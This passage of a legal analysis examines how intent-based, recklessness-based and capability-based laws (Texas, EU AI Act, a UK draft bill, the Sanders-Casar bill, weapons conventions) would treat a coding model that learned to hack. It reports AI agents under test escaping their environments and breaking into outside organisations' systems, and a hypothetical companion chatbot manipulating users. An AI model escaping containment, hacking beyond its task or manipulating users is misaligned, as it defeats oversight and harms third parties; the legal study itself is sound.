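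A message showing only that the manager saw the gap might not prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The legislators knew it would shut many women out of good jobs. The court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, and Texas courts have not yet interpreted the new act, but they may well read its intent wording the same way.

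Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a high-level description of the system's purpose and intended use, the type of data used in training, the company's performance measures and any known limitations. This is reasonable evidence of what a company says it wanted, though the company writes most of it. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue if the company corrects the violation in that time. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be corrected and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

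According to Driscoll's *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (2026), the attorney general filed no lawsuits and collected no penalties under the act in its first six months. Driscoll pointed out that the office could more easily sue under the state's older deceptive trade practices law, which has a lower threshold of proof. In October 2026 it used that law to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists two counts in the state's petition, one under the deceptive practices law and one under a law on children's online safety. The petition includes no count under the AI act, although it alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, which is one of the subjects the act's first prohibition covers.

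The most likely reason is the burden of proof. A press release quoted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) accuses the company of pursuing growth "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". That is an allegation of knowledge, but the AI act requires an aim. Other explanations are possible. Some of the deaths in the petition date from 2025, before the act took effect, and the older law doesn't have the same 60-day period for fixing violations. Texas has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model in the state until an independent evaluator has approved it, a far heavier control than anything in the AI act.

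Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that Texans have since elected a new attorney general, who has promised more regulation of industry. The new attorney general will inherit the same wording.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also refers to intention, but regulators can mostly establish it from documents. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software sold for sorting job applications generally counts as high-risk, which gives its provider a long list of duties, while the provider of much the same software sold for sorting holiday photographs has few.

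Article 5, which bans certain practices outright, has a broader test. It covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For example, a developer might reward a companion chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot might learn to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving. If one of them gave up a job to stay in touch with it, the developer could say that it never intended that. This would be a good defence in Texas, but it may not be under Article 5, because an effect is enough and, according to the Act's preamble, nobody need have intended the harm.

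Article 5 still mentions purpose, since the techniques it bans include "purposefully manipulative" ones. But the Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it to. Article 5 is therefore one of the few prohibitions in force that can apply to learned behaviour the developer did not want. It is also narrow, and none of its bans covers the ability to break into networks.

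The older idea of intended purpose became hard to apply while the Act was still under negotiation. In a collection of legal definitions published by Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount how the Commission proposed in April 2021 a framework based on intended purpose. After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, one model could write poems, mark essays, sort job applications and repair software, so its provider could either list no particular purpose or describe one too broad to be useful to a regulator. Parliament wanted public disclosures from the makers of all such models, while the member states' Council preferred a voluntary code. The final text regulated the models themselves in tiers, with more duties attached to those that pose large-scale risks.

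Purpose still matters once somebody builds a general model into a particular system. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses a language model to assess students. By giving the model a high-risk purpose, the teacher or the school might become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system, with duties of documentation and risk management. The teacher cannot inspect how the model was trained, and the developer, who knows how it works, did not choose this use. Rules based on intended purpose fit an undiscovered ability even less well, because nobody writes instructions for something they do not know the model can do.

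### The research exclusion and the 2026 inquiries

A developer's purpose can also exempt an activity from a law. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company that plans to sell its model can't use that exclusion, but it can use a second one, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

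That second exclusion is now in dispute, because agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations in 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent both companies requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether the models ran in environments they could not escape.

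Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides of the argument from interviews by the broadcaster Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that it was a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police the testing phase as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

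Scannell has the better reading on the escape itself. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use "for its intended purpose", and uses the same phrase to define real-world testing. An agent that breaks out of a test is not serving a purpose its provider intended, so neither definition fits. The exclusion contains no exception for activities that go wrong and cause damage in Europe, although the virus comparison shows why a legislature might want to cover escapes.

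The Commission has a stronger argument about what happened beforehand. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's duties for the most powerful models cover risks that may stem from their "development" as well as their sale and use. That word would add very little if everything before a sale were exempt. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also stressed in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. If the exclusion covered every aspect of that work, the Commission could require the evaluation but could not object to a company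 running it in an insecure environment. The companies can answer that the duties apply to particular models, and that none yet apply to a prototype nobody has sold.

According to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), each company had received and answered two requests by 25 November. In the second, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A Commission spokesman refused to publish the number of incidents. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission has not found either company in breach. If it does, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

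### Why the coding model escapes

The Texas act protects the coding company in several ways. The company's model does not incite or encourage anybody to commit a crime, and the company never intended it to. The attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty while the model stays on the company's servers, because the act rules out penalties for undeployed systems. If the company releases the model and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital, a separate clause protects a defendant when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way.

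A prosecutor might try to stretch the idea of intent, and English criminal law allows this to some extent. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the boy. The House of Lords held that a jury could find intention only if serious harm was a virtual certainty and the father had realised this. The trial judge had told the jurors that a "substantial risk" might be enough, so the Lords replaced the father's murder conviction with manslaughter. Lawyers call this kind of intention oblique intent, and it covers roughly what the *Model Penal Code* classifies as knowledge of a result.

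The coding company might be virtually certain that some customer will break into a network, even though it can't be virtually certain that any particular customer will. Suppose a million people use the model and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a successful break-in with it. The company should then expect about ten break-ins, and if the users act independently, the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

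Courts would probably not call this intention. Car makers are equally certain that people will die in their cars every year, and nobody thinks they intend those deaths. A customer who commits a crime also makes a free choice, which English law usually treats as breaking the chain of causation. In Texas, the argument would fail on the wording alone, because a company does not "intentionally aim" at something it would pay to prevent.

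### Not looking, and finding out later

The company might instead have avoided finding out. Courts call this wilful blindness and have long been reluctant to let people benefit from it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as knowing that it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

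After Claude Mythos Preview, a company training a strong coding model would struggle to deny the first condition. The second is harder to prove. An executive who cancels a planned hacking test because "we don't want that in writing" has probably met it, but a start-up that never budgeted for one has not. Because wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, proving both conditions would not satisfy a statute that requires an aim.

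A rule based only on intent discourages testing less than one based on knowledge. Knowing that a system has an ability is not the same as wanting it to, so a company has little to fear from a test result, but it also has no legal reason to pay for the test. If the company releases the system after a report reveals the ability, the report could still serve as indirect evidence of intent, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning one. Texas legislators addressed this by providing that a defendant who discovers a violation through testing, including adversarial testing, may not be found liable. This removes most of the legal risk of testing, but it is very generous because the clause does not expressly require the company to fix what it found.

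A company that does look may form a new intention afterwards. In criminal law, conduct that begins innocently can become an offence if the person later forms the required intention. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court treated the episode as one continuing act, so his later intention was enough for an assault. Similarly, a company may train a model innocently and then release it with a prohibited aim. The Texas act prohibits both developing and deploying a system with such an aim, so prosecutors could rely on the company's state of mind at release.

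The company's decisions after the report matter a great deal. If its sales staff advertise the model to criminals, they supply the missing intent. If it trains the model further on break-ins because customers will pay for the skill, it now intends the model to have that ability, though not necessarily to be used for crime. If it releases the model unchanged because programmers like it, it knows about the ability but has not shown that it intends it. If it only keeps the weights on its servers, it has done nothing new that it could have intended, even though a thief could copy them.

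British law already has an offence that covers some of these decisions. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or supply a program or data intending someone to use it for hacking. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. Because this second version requires belief rather than intent, it could apply to a coding company that read its test report and released the weights without safeguards, if prosecutors could prove that its managers held that belief. It does not cover making or keeping the model, and it is unclear whether a company "supplies" a model when customers send it requests over the internet and never receive a copy.

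### The case for intent rules

These gaps are partly a tradeoff for the advantages of intent rules. Prison and public condemnation are easier to justify for someone who chose to do harm than for someone who trained a useful model and got an ability they did not want. Intent rules also give fair warning. A developer knows before training whether it plans to help criminals, but not exactly which abilities will appear, so a criminal ban on the abilities themselves could make it an offender before it had a chance to comply.

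An intent requirement also protects people whose work looks dangerous from outside. Security researchers write attack programs every day to show that a flaw is real, and a rule aimed at criminal purpose lets them continue. In the United States, there is also a constitutional reason to require intent, since much of what a language model produces is text. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state may punish people for advocating crime only if they direct their words at producing imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Texas wording on inciting crime looks safer against a free speech challenge because it requires an aim, and the act also bars readings that would harm free speech.

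There was also a political case for basing the rules on intent. According to Driscoll, the Texas bill began in December 2024 as a broad framework with compulsory impact assessments, but its sponsor replaced it with the intent-based version because of opposition from industry and the Trump administration's hostility to regulation. Driscoll expects that version to survive federal challenges better than laws that require companies to test for bias. He may be right, although a law can last partly because it requires little of anyone.

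The best practical argument for rules based on intent is that they can reach people such as the seller of WormGPT. His chatbot reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that was trained with far less compute than the EU's threshold. Someone like him is unlikely to commission safety tests or report the results. But his advertisements are good evidence of what he intended, and police can use them before anyone is harmed.

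## Bills that punish recklessness and ban listed abilities

Two bills introduced in September 2026, one in London and one in Washington, could punish a developer who never advertised or wanted to build a criminal tool. Neither is law. Both would outlaw superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They also cover precursor capabilities, which are abilities that a law treats as signs of a more dangerous system or steps towards one. Both bills list breaking into computers as a precursor capability, so they matter to the coding company even if its model is nowhere near superintelligence.

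The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill, but his version may differ from ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

### What the British draft counts as dangerous

Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft doesn't compare AI with human intelligence.

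Clause 5 lists four precursor skills, which the Home Secretary would have to specify in regulations. They are attacking computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring substantial financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A model counts as having a skill only if it can use that skill "independently", without a person meaningfully controlling the main steps. If the coding company's test team ordered the break-in but left the model to find the flaws and choose a route, the model probably meets this condition.

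### Intention and recklessness

Clause 7 creates two offences. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence system or facilitate its development. The second is acting with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing either. Prosecutors would not have to show that a superintelligence ever existed.

The intentional offence is wider than it looks, because facilitation includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. The safety researcher who trains a small model to hack as a forecast is trying to improve such a skill, as is a security firm that trains a model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks. Clause 7 also rules out the defences that the work was for a good purpose or was part of other research. The researcher with a weak model could be guilty of the intentional offence, while the coding company with a much stronger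 model could be guilty only of the reckless one. The draft has no exemption for authorised testing and it binds the Crown, so even the government's AI Security Institute might risk committing an offence if it trained a model further to bring out its hacking ability.

Under Clause 8, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk and they went ahead despite it or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The definition can therefore cover someone who never noticed the risk.

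English law adopted a similar test in *R v Caldwell* (1981), when the House of Lords held that a person could be reckless without giving any thought to an obvious risk. The Lords abandoned that test for criminal damage in *R v G* (2003), after two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop and the fire spread to the building. The boys had expected the fire to burn itself out, and the Lords quashed their convictions because prosecutors had not proved that they were aware of the danger. Clause 8 is fairer than *Caldwell* in one respect, because it compares defendants with someone who has the same knowledge and resources.

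If recklessness requires awareness, a company can protect itself by never testing its models, which is a good reason to use the older approach for AI companies. Under clause 8, a well-funded laboratory could be reckless because it trained a strong coding model without considering the model's hacking ability.

The drawback is that clause 8 allows life imprisonment without requiring a death or gross negligence. English law also allows life sentences for gross negligence manslaughter, but only if someone has died and a jury finds the negligence bad enough to be criminal. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist committed this offence when he failed to notice that his patient's oxygen supply had come loose, and the patient died.

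### Presuming the risk from the result

The coding company learns only after training its model that the model can break into a defended network. To decide whether the company was reckless, a court has to ask how large the risk was during training.

Clause 8 makes prosecution easier by requiring a court to presume that a substantial risk existed if the person's activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or were materially connected with one. This is reasonable up to a point, because a bad result is some evidence that the activity was risky. But careful people also have bad luck, and if they far outnumber reckless people, they can account for a large share of the bad results.

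Suppose developers carry out 26 training runs for tutoring models. One run is careless and has a 50% chance of making the model much better at manipulating people. The other 25 are careful, and each has a 2% chance. On average, the careless run produces 0.5 such models, and the careful runs together produce the same number (25 × 0.02). If a court knows only that a model got much better at manipulation, its developer is as likely to have been careful as careless. The presumption treats both as having run a substantial risk, although the careful developers' risk was only 2%.

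For the coding company, the presumption would usually be right about hacking, since training a strong coding model is very likely to improve that skill. It is less convincing about superintelligence. The risk in clause 8 is that the company's activities could develop or facilitate a system able to overcome the police and the armed forces. A model that has gone from finding one flaw in ten to three in ten has materially improved at hacking, but it may still be useless at everything else such a system would need. A prosecutor could reply that improving a precursor skill facilitates superintelligence. If a court agreed, the reckless offence would cover much ordinary work on coding models.

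The draft also doesn't make clear whether a defendant can rebut this presumption. Another part of clause 8 applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption of risk has no such words. British courts would probably allow a rebuttal. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, most of the Law Lords thought human rights law required them to soften a statute that seemed to make the defendant prove his innocence.

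An unrebutted presumption would not by itself make the company guilty, because prosecutors would still have to show that its conduct was unreasonable. But if the company broke the rules on precautions in clause 13, and the breach was materially connected with the risk, the breach establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A company that filtered its data badly and then found that its model had become better at hacking could face both presumptions at once.

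Testing during training reduces the problem of timing. If the company tests a snapshot halfway through and finds that the model can already break into simple networks, the company knows about the ability for the rest of the run. Clause 8 requires the court to consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk", and clause 10 treats a continuing offence as a new one each day. A company that tests snapshots therefore has a chance to stop, and if it carries on, prosecutors have much better evidence against it.

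### The duties to take precautions

Clause 13 deals with unintended capabilities more directly than the rest of the draft. It would require the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against material improvements in precursor skills, and require developers to follow them. An improvement is material if an expert, using the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase in the model's capacity.

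The regulations must cover three subjects. Developers would have to screen their training data for material likely to improve a precursor skill and make sure that training did not reward behaviour that contributes to one. They would also have to identify and manage other abilities that could carry over into a precursor skill because they share techniques, knowledge or underlying competence with it.

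That last duty fits the coding model almost exactly, because its hacking skill comes from its programming skill. The duty not to reward contributing behaviour is harder to apply. Developers ordinarily teach a model to repair software by rewarding it for finding the input that makes a program fail, but this also teaches part of an attack. If the regulations prohibited every such reward, nobody could lawfully train a very good coding model in Britain. If they prohibited only rewards for completed break-ins, the coding company would already comply and its model would still learn to hack.

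The draft leaves that choice to ministers, but with some safeguards. Before making regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament an assessment that explains how each precaution should reduce the risk, with evidence that the precautions are adequate and restrict no more than necessary, and must review the assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk that its work will improve a precursor skill. These requirements would make careless regulation harder, but they can't fill gaps in the research. For example, researchers don't have a reliable way to filter a skill out of a coding model.

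A developer that breaks the regulations without a reasonable excuse commits a separate offence, punishable by a fine. Clause 20 of the draft mistakenly attaches the fine to clause 13(7), which is about the minister's review, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence.

### Automated research, penalties and reporting

Clause 14 again applies only to intentional conduct. It prohibits pursuing automated AI research, which the draft defines as enabling AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI system has that autonomy if it materially influences the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could stay within the law by having someone sign off each stage, though an inspector might find it hard to tell whether that person understood what they were signing. A company that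 merely discovers that its coding model is good at AI research does not commit this offence.

An individual convicted under clause 7 or clause 14 could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines for a continuing offence. For an offence under clause 7, the court must also order relevant weights, training data, code and hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

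Employees could be liable too. Clause 22 treats anyone wholly or partly responsible for another person's offence as having committed it. An individual has a defence only if they can show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who only cleaned data might well succeed with this defence, but the coding company's test team would find it harder because they wrote the report.

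To stop people hiding such results, clause 23 would require the government to set up a scheme for reporting accidents and unintended results without fear of prosecution. The scheme would protect only people who can show that they took prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The government would have six months from the bill's passage to create it, but the Act would come into force three months after passage, so the offences could apply before the scheme exists.

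Clause 29 contains the most useful power for dealing with a developer that did nothing wrong. A minister who reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security can order the developer to stop or restrict an activity for up to six months, and can renew the order. The minister can do this even if the developer has broken no rule, and the developer commits an offence only if it disobeys without a reasonable excuse. This avoids the difficulties of clause 8, because the minister needs evidence about what the model can do now and doesn't have to work out what its developers should have thought a year earlier.

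### The American bill's definitions

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, drew up the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in response to recent failures of control. Sanders's office announced the plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which cited the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test in July and systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had hacked other companies outside "their intended functions". The bill itself followed on 23 September.

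*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would count a system as superintelligence if it outperformed people at mental work across most fields or tasks, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals people at most tasks may arrive well before one that beats them, so the broader definition could apply much sooner.

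The bill also defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In their announcement, the sponsors also objected to systems that can subvert shutdown commands, and that capacity may be the sixth.

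Some of these abilities are very common. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so it has the capacity to deceive humans. People worry about chatbots that set out to deceive their users, but few have that tendency. If "capacity" in the bill has its literal meaning, that one characteristic could cover nearly every modern language model.

"Could lead to" is also a very loose test. Memory, planning and ordinary programming could all lead to superintelligence if developers improved them enough. The loose wording matters little if the six characteristics are a complete list. But if they are only examples, developers would have to guess what else the bill prohibits, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a sentencing law that named certain crimes and then added any other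 conduct presenting "a serious potential risk" of injury. It struck down the added words as too vague.

### What the American bill prohibits

According to Schlangen, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the listed characteristics, and deployment includes use inside the company. The possession ban handles the timing problem differently from the British draft. Even if the coding company trained its model innocently, it would still have the model after the test team reported. From then on it would be knowingly keeping a prohibited system, so prosecutors wouldn't need to prove what the company foresaw during training.

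A possession ban also demands a lot. Someone who finds an illegal gun in a newly bought house can hand it to the police, but the coding company would have to give up a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that repairs software for thousands of customers. Sanders and Casar's summary suggests a less drastic option, since their proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities as well as the destruction of superintelligence. But a company can't easily remove hacking skill from a finished model.

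Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American criminal courts generally follow the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, as the Supreme Court did in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages. If courts read the bill that way, prosecutors would have to show that a developer was aware of the risk, so the American standard would be harder to prove than clause 8 of the British draft.

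That requirement would protect few developers of strong coding models, because they know what happened with Claude Mythos Preview. But a small company adapting a downloaded model for hospital paperwork might not realise that the model could hack.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan.

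### The coding model under both bills

| Stage | British draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | It must take precautions and must not be reckless about superintelligence | The pause stops the work if training takes 10^25 or more operations |
| The test team reports the break-in | A court can presume that training carried a substantial risk | The company knows that the model has a listed characteristic |
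| The company keeps the weights | No offence of possession, but a minister may intervene | Possession is prohibited |
| The company releases the model | No specific ban unless the model is a superintelligence system | Deployment is prohibited |

The last row shows a surprising gap in the British draft. Clause 9 prohibits deploying a superintelligence system, but no clause prohibits releasing a model merely because it has a precursor skill. A minister who was told in time could stop the release with an emergency direction.

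A company that bought a finished hacking model from abroad would also avoid most of the British offences, because they apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. But a laboratory that did a substantial part of the technical or organisational work in London could be liable even if the chips were in another country.

### Whether precautions would be enough

Under the British draft, a developer could comply by taking precautions, at least if its models were narrow or weak. A company training a model to read X-rays could filter its data, avoid rewarding anything like hacking and document its checks. If the model learned to hack anyway, the company would have good evidence that it had behaved reasonably.

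A company training a strong coding model would be in a worse position. Under Clause 8, the court would consider extra precautions, but not those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence system once it exists. That exclusion might cover limiting access to vetted customers and blocking suspicious requests, the measures that work best against misuse. The precautions that count most are those that stop an ability from developing, and they are least reliable when that ability is hacking. Depending on how ministers wrote the regulations, the company might be able to comply only by training a weaker model or none at all.

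The American bill is stricter. Careful work might save a developer from conviction for recklessness, but if its model had a prohibited ability, the developer still could not lawfully keep or use it. A developer could be sure of complying only by not training any model likely to have one of the listed characteristics, which would rule out the models a company needs to compete in coding.

### The objections and the replies

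Schlangen mainly objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true, but it isn't a strong objection by itself, because governments control explosives and dangerous germs before anyone is hurt. A rule that applied only after a break-in would also fail to protect the first victim.

Schlangen's argument that the bill would outlaw models already in use is stronger. The bill's sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both are listed characteristics. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could argue over whether that help "greatly" accelerates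 research, but the bill also covers automating it.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A narrow model that looks for new drugs might be safe, but his reply doesn't address the possession ban, which would seem to cover the general models that programmers and scientists already use every day. The sponsors should either say that they want to withdraw those models or set the threshold of ability high enough to exclude them.

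The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he opposes this bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published before the sponsors released the text, Marcus (2026) called a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and warned that a unilateral ban would leave the United States behind. He also thought the proposal was naive about benchmarks. A regulator would have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare AI with an average adult or the best expert, and Marcus worried that authoritarians could "play games with the rules".

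He quoted wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre as a better model. It would let developers continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build more powerful ones only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could align, control and oversee them. The coding company would be judged on whether it can control its model rather than on whether the model can hack, which would leave room for precautions such as strong security and restricted access. The American bill's charters might work in a similar way, but the ban on superintelligence would remain whatever a developer could prove.

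The sponsors respond to concerns about international competition by saying that the United States should pursue agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere. ControlAI likewise presents a British ban as a first step towards an international agreement, and its draft would require the government to seek one. Neither approach removes the disadvantage of acting first, which depends on whether other countries follow. Casar also rejected reliance on voluntary commitments, saying that "is not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors have a fair point about such promises. In their announcement, they noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause under certain conditions, and accused the companies of taking no meaningful steps to honour this.

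Some people in the industry support the American bill despite its drawbacks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two of them, an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

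### Prospects

The British bill will be hard to pass because Parliament passes few bills from MPs who are not ministers unless the government supports them, and these bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the session. Even if this one fails, ministers could reuse parts of it, such as the emergency direction in clause 29, which would work without the offence of recklessness.

The American bill also has little chance of passing in its present form. Cappelletti gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race that the United States must win. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

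Sanders and Casar were still promoting the bill on 1 December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But in November Casar had also proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, which he thought might attract some Republicans. It was aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. If the skinny bill covered only the automation of AI research, the coding company could keep a model that breaks into networks, as long as it did not also use that model to build the next one.

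## The purpose test in the biological and chemical weapons conventions

The possession ban in the American bill would depend on what a system can do, regardless of its owner's purpose. The biological and chemical weapons conventions also ban possession, but they deal with substances that people need in bulk for peaceful reasons, such as chlorine for drinking water. Their drafters could not outlaw everything capable of killing, so they made the ban depend mainly on why someone holds a substance. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI.

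The UN General Assembly approved the text of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, according to the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov. The convention took effect in 1975, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that it had 189 member states by August 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Both conventions bind governments, which must then pass laws that bind people and companies.

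### The test, step by step

Under Article I of the BWC, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes, other biological agents or toxins (poisons made by living things) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Peaceful purposes include preventing disease and protecting people from attack.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sets out its purpose test in Article II. Paragraph 1 defines toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

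An inspector applying this to a drum in a warehouse would start with the contents. Paragraph 2 covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes", regardless of its origin or method of production. That includes a huge number of ordinary substances.

The inspector would then need to know what the drum is for. Paragraph 9 permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits work on protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't rely on poisoning as a method of warfare, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. An army can use a very poisonous rocket fuel, for instance, because it isn't using the fuel as a poison.

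Last, the inspector would check whether the type and amount of the chemical fit the purpose. The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, calls this the principle of consistency. A few invented cases show how the steps work together.

| What somebody holds | Purpose they give | Do type and quantity fit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine for a city's waterworks | Treating water | Yes | Lawful |
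| Chlorine in barrels rigged to burst on landing | Treating water | No | Chemical weapon |
| A few hundred milligrams of nerve agent | Testing gas masks | Yes | Lawful |
| Five tonnes of the same nerve agent | Testing gas masks | No | Chemical weapon |

Shells and other devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons even when empty, so a government cannot escape the ban by storing the shells and the chemicals separately.

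### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

Diplomats at first saw no way to regulate chemicals used in both war and industry during peacetime. A committee at a 1922 conference in Washington concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of any war gas, because industry was using several of them in growing amounts. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that some delegates wanted to limit quantities, but most thought even this impractical. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production.

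By the late 1920s, diplomats had accepted that preventing chemical warfare meant banning preparations for it as well. They therefore needed a way to distinguish a weapons plant from an ordinary chemical works. Slides from The Trench (2015) trace the foundations of the general-purpose criterion to a League of Nations report of May 1932. The criterion went into a draft disarmament treaty, but the conference negotiating it broke up in 1934 without an agreement.

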